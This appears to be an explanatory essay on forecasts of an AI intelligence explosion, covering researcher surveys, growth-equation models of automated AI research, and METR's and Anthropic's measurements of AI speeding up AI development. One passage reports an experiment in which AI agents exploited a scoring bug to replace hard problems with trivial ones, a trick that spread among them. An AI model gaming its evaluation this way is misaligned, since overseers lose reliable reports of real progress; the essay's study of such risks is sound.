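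The third question is harder to fit with the others. If the argument is right, one might expect the tenfold speed-up within about five years of HLMI, since HLMI could do all research and development. But if the probability of dramatically faster progress rises evenly from 20% two years after HLMI to 80% after 30 years, it is only about 26% at five years, so an even chance that the argument is correct looks too high.

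The mismatch may come from the wording. The argument is only that feedback "could" speed up progress this much, and a person can agree with that without predicting that it will. The five years also start when AI is doing nearly all research, which might be long after HLMI first exists if laboratories are slow to hand over the work. The medians may also come from partly different people, because each respondent answers only some of the questions.

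Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent didn't expect an intelligence explosion overall but gave it substantial credence. This seems fair. The 80% figure isn't strong evidence that respondents expected one, because "dramatic" isn't quantified and 30 years is long enough for steady automation to change a great deal.

The answers have also barely changed. Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which HLMI was 50% likely moved 14 years earlier, but only one of these five medians changed. Researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, evidently without coming to expect a much shorter next step. The medians may hide some changes of opinion, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If many respondents choose 10%, quite a few others can change their answers without moving the median.

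### Who says it already exists?

By October 2026, some researchers thought that some of these milestones had already been reached. In a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers that month, 22.3% (about 23 people) said that AGI existed, 5.9% (about six) said that superintelligence did, and 26.2% (about 27) said that AI capable of accelerating its own development did.

If the same people answered all three questions, at least 17 of the 23 who believed that AGI had arrived thought that superintelligence had not, so most of them treated the two as separate milestones. At least four people must have believed that AI was already speeding up its own development without believing that AGI had arrived, which is possible if the speed-up needs only skill at AI research.

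The sample is too small to say which belief is more common, since the four-person difference between AGI and self-accelerating AI could easily be chance. Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 researchers at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share who believe in AGI would run from about 14% to 30%. The respondents also may not be typical of AI researchers, because a media company's survey may attract people with strong opinions.

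The vague wording is a bigger difficulty. To count as AGI, a system only had to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, and reasonable people can disagree about how wide. "Accelerating its own development" could mean a runaway process or a model that saves its developers a few hours' programming a week. Respondents could all examine much the same systems, so their disagreement probably reflects where they draw these lines more than what AI can do. This makes it risky to compare the 5.9% with a forecast from another survey, such as the 0% of AAAI fellows who in 2016 expected superintelligence within ten years.

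Most policy specialists in a recent survey expected AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards, according to Mariami Tkeshelashvili's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Institute for Security and Technology). Their views matter because some of them work in the US government, but they are not a sample of AI researchers, and their expectations may partly reflect what AI companies have told them.

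### What conditional questions reveal

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined forecast reached 50% for full automation of labour 69 years later than for HLMI, but answers to the conditional question suggest a much shorter wait. The median respondent to that question gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. Such AI would amount to full automation of labour, except perhaps on cost. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the gap between two median dates isn't a forecast of the delay between the events.

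A conditional question also lets people who doubt that human-level AI will arrive estimate what would follow if it did, though it can be hard for them to answer. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the 17.8% of respondents who said that no method would ever contribute to HLMI still had to imagine that it existed and estimate how quickly something better would follow. Some may have answered 0% because they rejected the premise, which would make the lag look longer than the other respondents expected.

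A single percentage also doesn't show whether the lag depends on when HLMI arrives. Respondents may have thought it did, since the AGI participants expected both the earliest HLMI and the shortest lag. Surveys could test this by asking each person to estimate the lag twice, once assuming HLMI arrives early and once assuming it arrives late.

Sandberg and Bostrom took the reverse approach at a conference on machine intelligence in January 2011. They fixed the lag at five years and asked the 35 respondents whether they could think of a milestone that, once reached, would make them expect human-level AI within that time. Some named AI as capable as a rat or a monkey. Others named AI as capable as a child of seven or eight, or a human-level AI researcher, and one thought the milestone had already been passed. The question was about reaching human-level AI, but surveys could ask the same about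 superhuman AI. Unlike dates or percentages, the answers would show which abilities respondents think matter most for the next step.

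## Models of AI that speeds up AI research

Economists and AI researchers have tried to calculate what would happen if a machine could do AI research as well as people. The result depends mainly on whether better software increases AI's research output faster than further improvements get harder to find. The central estimates suggest that it does, but most of their error ranges include the possibility that it doesn't. Most of these models measure how efficiently AI software runs, so they are better for forecasting the pace of progress than the date of superhuman AI.

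### The growth equation

The basic equation comes from economics. As Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to model technological progress when new ideas get harder to find. If A is the level of technology and E is the amount of research effort, then, leaving out a constant, the rate of progress is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

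The number λ (lambda) measures the returns to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress, but if λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the effort. The number β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves its percentage growth rate unless effort increases.

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero. Jones suggested that technology has still kept growing exponentially because better technology allowed the population to grow.

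AI could supply extra researchers much faster than a growing population does. Suppose that AI does all AI research, A is the efficiency of AI software, and the number of computer chips stays the same. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The equation then becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1+e}, \qquad e = \lambda - \beta$$

where c sets the speed at the start. If e is below zero, each doubling of A takes longer than the last. If e is exactly zero, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If e is above zero, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, so infinitely many fit into a finite period.

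### A worked example

Let A start at 1 and c be 0.69, so that A would double in about a year at its initial growth rate. The table shows A for three values of e.

| Years from the start | e = −0.2 | e = 0 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 7.9 | 14 |
| 5 | 14 | 32 | 350 |
| 7 | 29 | 125 | 22 million |

In the last column, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, so A becomes infinite after 1/(0.69 × 0.2) ≈ 7.2 years. Halving e to 0.1 would lengthen that to 14.5 years.

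After one year, the highest and lowest values of A differ by only about 10%, which would be hard to detect with rough measurements of software efficiency. By the fifth year, the highest is 25 times the lowest. Genewein and colleagues point out that this makes forecasting very difficult, because a small difference between the forces speeding up research and those slowing it down is hard to measure early on but has a very large effect later.

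Real growth would level off before A became infinite, but as Ord notes, the equation could still describe its early part well. In the example, A passes 1,000 after about 5.4 years. If growth stopped there, the equation would have described more than five years of progress correctly, even though its prediction for the eighth year was absurd.

Growth can also fall between exponential and a singularity. The three outcomes above arise because economists usually assume that the rate of progress depends on A raised to some power. Ord shows that if the rate is A × log(A) instead, A eventually outgrows any exponential but stays finite at every date. Starting from 2, A would reach about 170 after two units of time and over a million after three. AI progress could therefore keep speeding up without heading towards a singularity in the mathematical sense.

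### Estimates of the returns

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on software improvements because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centres take years to build.

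Their main evidence is a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, published by Epoch AI. It estimated the ratio of λ to β, known as r, from past progress in three subfields of AI research. An r above 1 is equivalent to an e above zero. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval excludes values below 1, at which growth would slow down.

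Chan and colleagues average the central estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so e is 0.39. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If AI took over all the research at that pace and each doubling took 76% as long as the last, progress would become ten times faster after about 17 months. By the same arithmetic, A would become infinite after 19 months, so the equation would have to stop applying very soon after the tenfold speedup, where they take their result.

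A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If the ratio r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with a λ of 1, and more than three and a half years with a λ of 0.5. Both would still be dramatic, but the slower one would give people much more time to notice what was happening.

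At the lower ends of the intervals, however, with an r of 0.73 and a λ of 1, each doubling would take 30% longer than the last, and the fifth would take over a year.

The estimates may be too high because Ho and Whitfill's data come from a period when developers were rapidly increasing their use of computing power, so some of the progress credited to software may have depended on more chips. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better tools, which could make them too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting the authors who published in each field, which could bias the result in either direction.

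The equation itself is also uncertain, because economists have mostly checked it against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than growth in an intelligence explosion would be. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test the influential models of take-off, as independent researchers do with climate models. The September paper isn't independent in this sense, because two of its authors, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, also wrote a 2025 report on whether automating AI research would cause a software explosion.

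### More researchers or better ones?

If A measures how efficiently AI runs, a thousandfold increase means a thousand times as many AI researchers, each no more intelligent than before. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion and notes that nobody has yet modelled an explosion in intelligence itself. He regards the efficiency model as a lower bound, because AI could also spend some of its research time making itself more intelligent.

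A company with an expert-level AI system might have millions of AI researchers from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about ten trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. If each AI researcher used that many a day, OpenAI could run 20 million of them, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error. This assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than current ones. Leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. The 17-month calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate gain from this much larger workforce.

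Whether millions of copies of an AI would count as superhuman AI depends on the definition. If each copy were as good as a human expert and they worked together well, they might outperform tens of thousands of experts, as Genewein and colleagues' definition requires. But many people imagine superintelligence as a single mind greater than the best human mind, and none of the copies would be that.

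A could instead measure how efficiently developers train AI, so a higher A would mean more capable systems. The equation then assumes that these gains in ability are worth a proportionate increase in the number of researchers, an assumption Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable". The gains could be worth much more, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Either way, no particular value of A corresponds to AI surpassing the best people, so the equation alone can't give a date for superhuman AI.

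### What would slow the growth

AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu suggesting that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. In that case, a company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't run more full-size experiments, however many AI researchers it had. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for training runs by the same factor. But researchers can already learn something from small experiments, and nobody knows how much more they could learn from them with better methods.

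Data may be a smaller obstacle in AI research than in other fields. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. But an AI system doing AI research could test a change to a model and see whether it helped, much as models already learn from checkable problems in mathematics and coding. An AI system working on biology might have to wait for cells to grow before it saw a result.

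Tasks that AI can't do could also hold up the rest of the work. A 2026 model by Davidson, Basil Halperin and others found that an explosion could still happen if AI automated research on both software and hardware quickly enough. Chan and colleagues treat this as indirect evidence, because there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would matter.

Finally, each cycle of the feedback loop takes time. Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity unless this "generation time" rapidly approaches zero. In the example with an e of 0.2, the eleventh doubling of A would have to take only 2.8 months, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving an existing model or by making training faster.

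A minimum generation time rules out a true singularity, but progress could still be very fast. If each generation took a month and doubled A, software would become 4,096 times as efficient in a year. Limits on experiments could matter more in practice, since they might prevent each generation from being much better than the last.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project simulates the automation of AI research in stages instead of starting with fully automated research. The first milestone is the automated coder, an AI system so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At that point, people might still choose which experiments to run.

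The project originally used METR's time horizons to forecast when AI would reach this milestone. But it is unclear how long a task AI would have to complete to qualify, or whether any finite length would be enough. A 2026 update added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which the project prefers, based on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

A simple version of it needs three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, estimates that AI makes engineers at leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from summer 2026, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. If AI currently made engineers only 20% faster, the same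 calculation would give 33 months.

The next stage ends when AI is better than people at AI research as a whole. This depends largely on research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn the right lessons from them. The authors estimate how quickly AI's taste improves as it becomes more capable. They also estimate, at the median, that the taste of a company's top researchers is worth about four times that of its median researcher. So even if AI wrote all the code instantly, better taste could greatly increase what a company learned from the same chips.

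The later milestones cover more than AI research. One is AI that at least matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the last is superintelligence. The time between milestones depends on how quickly computing power grows and, much as in the simpler equation, on whether AI's research ability improves faster than research gets harder. The 2026 update also accounts for companies having to train a new model to benefit from some software improvements, which makes very fast take-offs less likely.

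Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead then adjust the model's results for factors it doesn't include. Lifland shortens his take-off forecasts because the model leaves out AI's effect on the design and production of chips. Halstead limits the time from an automated coder to expert-level AI. In each simulation, he randomly chooses a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, to allow for faster chip production. He also gives a 25% chance to a minimum of six months, in case of unforeseen delays.

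Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of the automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Kokotajlo, who expects the automated coder earlier, compared actual events with *AI 2027*, a scenario the project published in 2025, and judged that progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's speed. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at that rate, or in early 2028 at 60% of the scenario's speed.

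Kokotajlo is a little more confident because his different methods give similar dates. He chose the inputs for all of them, which makes their agreement weaker evidence, though he did so before calculating the results. Lifland makes a larger allowance for errors. An earlier version of the model implied December 2028 for a similar but slightly harder milestone, but he put it in 2030, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

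All these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically possible, so they aren't overall probabilities. If there were a 20% chance that governments or companies would slow development enough to delay the automated coder beyond January 2030, Halstead's 60% would become 48%.

### DeepMind's four pathways

The AI Futures Project's model follows one main route to superhuman AI. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, and consider only scaling suitable for fitting a forecast to past data. The computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on chips by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by at least three. Multiplying these gives about 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold growth in effective computing power each year. It is unclear how much this growth would increase AI's abilities.

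The other routes are harder to forecast. New algorithms might need much less data or energy, but nobody can say when someone will discover them. The benefit of large groups of AI systems probably depends on whether the work can be divided. AI could improve AI by writing better code, producing better training data, or letting systems specialise and put the time they save into further improvement. The routes can reinforce each other, since a new algorithm would make every copy in a group cheaper to run.

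Genewein and colleagues list seven sources of friction and something that might counter each one.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good new training material | Simulations, data generated by AI, methods that need less data |
| Money and resources | Spending on chips, energy and data centres can't keep growing | Income from AI, more efficient software and hardware |
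| Current methods | Large neural networks turn out not to be enough for AGI | New methods, perhaps discovered with AI's help |
| Harder research | The easy discoveries run out | More and better AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI trained on human ideas can't form new concepts | Learning by interacting with the world, large groups of AI systems |
| Evaluation | There is no fast, reliable test of general ability beyond human level | Tests written by AI, AI assistance for human judges |
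| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to restrictions | Commercial and military competition |

The evaluation problem matters especially for self-improvement, because a system that keeps every change that raises its score will also keep changes that exploit mistakes in the scoring. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A self-improving research loop that exploited its scoring in this way could report rapid progress without making any.

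The increasing difficulty of research may matter less if AI researchers are cheap to run. With effective computing power growing tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months, enough to offset the fall in research productivity that chipmakers saw over four decades. Part of that growth comes from higher spending, though. With a constant budget, cheaper chips and better algorithms would take about two years to provide the same increase.

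Most of the frictions could stop progress at any level of ability. There is no obvious reason, for instance, why funding would run out just as AI matched a typical person. The abstraction barrier is the main exception, because it would limit AI to concepts people already have. A model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably not discover general relativity. Even with this barrier, running many copies might take a group of systems well past human level.

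Genewein and colleagues therefore think progress is unlikely to stall exactly at human level. With low confidence, they expect it either to level off before AGI or to continue fairly smoothly to at least a weak form of ASI. This is a reason to think superhuman AI is fairly likely once human-level AI exists. It is a weaker reason if ASI means outperforming tens of thousands of experts, because progress could pass the level of one typical person and still stall far short of that standard.

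### The case against a take-off

The equation already accounts for Thorstad's objection that ideas get harder to find, through β. In his own example of computer chips, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, which implies an r of about 5. If AI did the research and each doubling of transistors doubled the number of AI researchers, progress would accelerate rapidly. Chips also need factories, and that research effort included spending on equipment, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to AI software. But the example shows that falling research productivity doesn't by itself rule out an explosion.

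Thorstad's stronger objection is that acceleration may not last long enough. In the 17-month calculation, software has to become about 360 times as efficient before progress is ten times faster. If physical limits or a shortage of good ideas stopped improvement at 50 times the starting efficiency, the peak speed-up would be less than fivefold. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 and that nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then. The estimates of r can't resolve this uncertainty because they are based on past progress.

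Another objection is that computers have helped design better computers for decades without setting off an explosion. Chan and colleagues reply that people still did much of the work, which limited the feedback. If AI took over a growing share of research, each improvement in software would speed up a larger part of the process. This is plausible, but the conclusion then depends on AI taking over nearly all the work, including the parts hardest to automate.

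Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will transform society so suddenly. As Genewein and colleagues summarise their view, AI may be a "normal technology". Its effects could be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and they could come slowly enough for societies to adapt without great disruption.

Slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't necessarily stop an explosion in AI research. A hospital may need years to approve and install a new system, but an AI company can give a model it has developed to its own researchers the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be wrong about AI laboratories even if they are right about society as a whole. Chan and colleagues themselves accept that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly speed up other technology, because physical experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

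The disagreement is harder to resolve if AI research also depends heavily on the outside world. If developers need customers' experience to learn what to improve, or large profits to pay for the next generation of chips, slow adoption would slow research too. However, Genewein and colleagues think it would be a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would make almost no difference. That seems right, but the effect could still be much smaller than a tenfold increase in the pace of progress.

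### Which milestone comes first?

Chan and colleagues think AI may well automate AI research before most other work. Nearly all AI research is done on computers, and it has many clear measures of success. AI companies also know this work better than any other, have plenty of data about how they do it, and would gain a large advantage over competitors by automating it.

AI researchers may expect a different order. When AI Impacts asked them what would be automated last, their most common answer was computer and mathematical work. If they are right, research might be one of the last things AI learns to do, and human-level AI in most other fields would give plenty of warning before an explosion. Chan and colleagues' view implies instead that the explosion could begin while AI was still worse than people at many ordinary jobs.

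How narrow an AI can be and still do AI research depends on what the research requires. Writing code and running tests are well-defined tasks that developers can train a model to do. Deciding which unexplored idea deserves a month of computing time may require something closer to flexible AI, because the most useful problems often differ from earlier ones.

The speed-up could also begin before AI did all the research. Chan and colleagues cite *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) on "self-sustaining acceleration", which begins when AI can keep speeding up AI progress without more human researchers, more computing power for training or growth in any other outside input. An explosion in their sense requires this, but self-sustaining acceleration could be too slow to count as an explosion. If each doubling took 99% as long as the last, progress would be accelerating, but it would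 take 69 doublings to become twice as fast.

Once an explosion started, other milestones might follow in an unusual order. AI could soon surpass people in mathematics, programming and other fields where computers can check the results. Biology and engineering might take longer because experiments take time. HLMI, the strict form of human-level AI, might come last, since machines would also need to do every physical task more cheaply than people. AI could shorten the wait by helping to design better robots, but companies would still have to build them.

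The September paper doesn't give a probability for an explosion. It extends the recent trend in time horizons to suggest, tentatively, that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete AI research projects lasting several months, and it says full automation is possible within a few years. It argues that governments should prepare in advance, because an explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. Its proposals include having companies report how much they spend on human researchers, on experiments and on running AI researchers. Without those figures, outsiders can't make good estimates of the returns that determine whether progress would accelerate.

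## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. That autumn, employees using the company's best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. These figures could all be right, because the first measures how much of the work AI does, the second how much faster people get their work done, and the third how much faster AI improves. Only the third can directly show whether a singularity-like regime has begun.

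### From a share to a speed-up

Suppose a research project used to take 100 days, and AI takes over tasks that filled 80 of them. If AI does those tasks in no time and the rest take as long as before, the project takes 20 days, so it is five times as fast. Any further speedup has to come from shortening the remaining 20 days. If AI instead halves the time for its 80 days of tasks, the project takes 60 days and is about 1.7 times as fast.

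In general, if AI takes over a share p of the original working time and does those tasks s times as fast, the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

| Share of original working time | Those tasks twice as fast | Ten times as fast | In no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Automating the last few tasks raises the maximum speed-up most. Going from 80% to 90% of tasks automated doubles it, and so does going from 90% to 95%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gives companies a growing incentive to hand over the remaining human work. Anthropic has reported that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for a person. Without the wait, a session would be about five times as fast, but the person would lose the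 chance to correct Claude's work.

The calculation works only if the share refers to time that people would otherwise have spent. Suppose a team writes 100 lines of code a week by hand, and AI then adds 900 lines that nobody would have bothered to write. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the team's original work takes as long as it did before. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, also points out that if other work takes up half of a team's time and the code can't be useful without it, faster coding can at most double the team's output.

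Faster research also doesn't necessarily speed up AI progress by the same amount, because experiments need computing power. If doubling the pace of progress takes four times the research effort, five times the effort makes progress only 2.2 times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that a leading AI company with the most brilliant staff in the world, but a hundredth of the computing power, would probably make less progress than leading companies do today.

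### How much of the work AI does

In January 2025, AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code. Chan and colleagues report that the share had passed 80% by May 2026, and by November it had passed 90%. The share can't rise much further, so it will soon be of little use for measuring whether AI is contributing more to research.

Anthropic's R&D automation index is more informative because it accounts for how much people direct the work. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI is fully autonomous. At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), AI does large parts of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the parts together. At AL4 ("AI leads"), AI does most of the task from a general request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result.

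Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and they might overstate how much of it Claude led. If the rating model changed between February and August, some of the increase could also come from a change in how strictly the work was rated.

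Even perfect ratings wouldn't determine the speed-up, because the same index can correspond to different time savings. Suppose the levels describe shares of the original working time, and Claude takes no time on the 26% of work it leads. If it saves no time elsewhere, the work goes about 1.4 times as fast. If it also halves the time for the roughly 64% of work at AL3, the work goes about 2.4 times as fast.

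An average can also hide a feedback loop, because Claude might lead every task in one line of research while people still do most of the work elsewhere. So Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish the levels for each type of task and identify any line of research in which AI leads every step.

OpenAI reports that in November 2026 its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The effect on output depends on how much an agent gets done in a workday. If it got as much done as a person, total output would be 6.7 times as high as without agents. If it got done what a person does in one hour of an eight-hour day, total output would be about 70% higher. Large projects can also distort the average. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which comes to about 110,000 eight-hour workdays.

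In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction. This claim is about what AI can do and is based on OpenAI's own measurements. People still set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), a person had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Using the agents for such tasks may still save time, but how much depends on how long the person spent helping.

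### How much faster people work

Anthropic's figure of 12 comes mainly from informal polls of its employees on Slack. Employees had reported about half that gain a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered without much thought and an individual's gain isn't the same as the company's.

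People can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, and randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, a Japanese article about the trial, reports that tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown itself probably doesn't apply to current models, but the gap between their estimates and the measured result is a good reason not to trust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

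METR (2026) raised similar doubts in May about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the survey's small sample and the wording and format of its questions, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its case about the risk from automated research. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated.

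The polls are still consistent with METR's estimate that progress has doubled in speed. If AI made people 12 times as fast at tasks that used to take 55% of their time, and no faster at anything else, they would work about twice as fast overall.

Independent tests suggest that those other tasks include some of the most important parts of research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few for a reliable failure rate, but the result fits with the models' failures in Hong's trial of real tasks from Epoch AI and with the short time horizons that Naam found for companies' internal tasks. All three are evidence about what AI can do without much help, so they don't rule out large time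 savings when a good researcher chooses the question and checks the result.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, as Bot Mutiny notes in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

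METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's data included three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released.

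The confidence interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for why the all-developer figure is lower. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case competitors' scores are a less reliable guide to real ability.

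METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it is very unsure.

That 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7 (2 / 1.2).

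Outsiders can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a plausible reason to withhold them, but the 80% remains an expert guess because others can't reproduce it.

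### Has progress sped up across the industry?

Epoch AI's own capabilities index shows a much smaller change. The highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the highest score rose only slightly faster than usual.

This doesn't refute METR's estimate. Epoch AI measures the best model available from any company, whereas METR measured how fast one company's models improved, including some that hadn't been released. Including unreleased models makes a large difference. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with the Mythos models and otherwise no change in pace. If other companies also have better models than they have released, the public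 record understates current progress. But one company's models can improve unusually fast for a year without the whole industry accelerating.

A doubling in the pace of AI progress isn't in itself a sign that AI is responsible. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the highest score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. Something other than automated research must have caused most of that earlier speed-up, because it began when AI wrote very little of the code at Anthropic and probably at other leading companies. METR, however, had much better data for separating the causes of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

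METR accepts that the index may exaggerate real improvements in ability, because most of its tasks have answers that are easy to check. A claim about acceleration also depends partly on the choice of scale, as it does with Elo ratings.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026) explains its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, not to more computing power or other inputs.

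Anthropic's assessments changed quickly. In its August risk report, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. In September, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In its report on Haiku 5.5, it put the figure at 1.7. By early November, it was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR thinks the August report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

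Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, thinks the threshold has been crossed. That reading is reasonable, but it depends partly on whether AI has to account for the whole doubling. If AI multiplies the pace by only 1.7, the threshold has been crossed only if "plausibly attributable" allows other causes to account for the rest.

The other is the comparison period. METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If an earlier sustained rate was 20% faster than METR's baseline, Anthropic's current pace is about 1.7 times that rate, below the threshold.

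### Is the acceleration feeding on itself?

Progress could double in speed when AI takes over most of the coding and then stay at that pace, so crossing the threshold wouldn't show that a singularity-like regime had begun.

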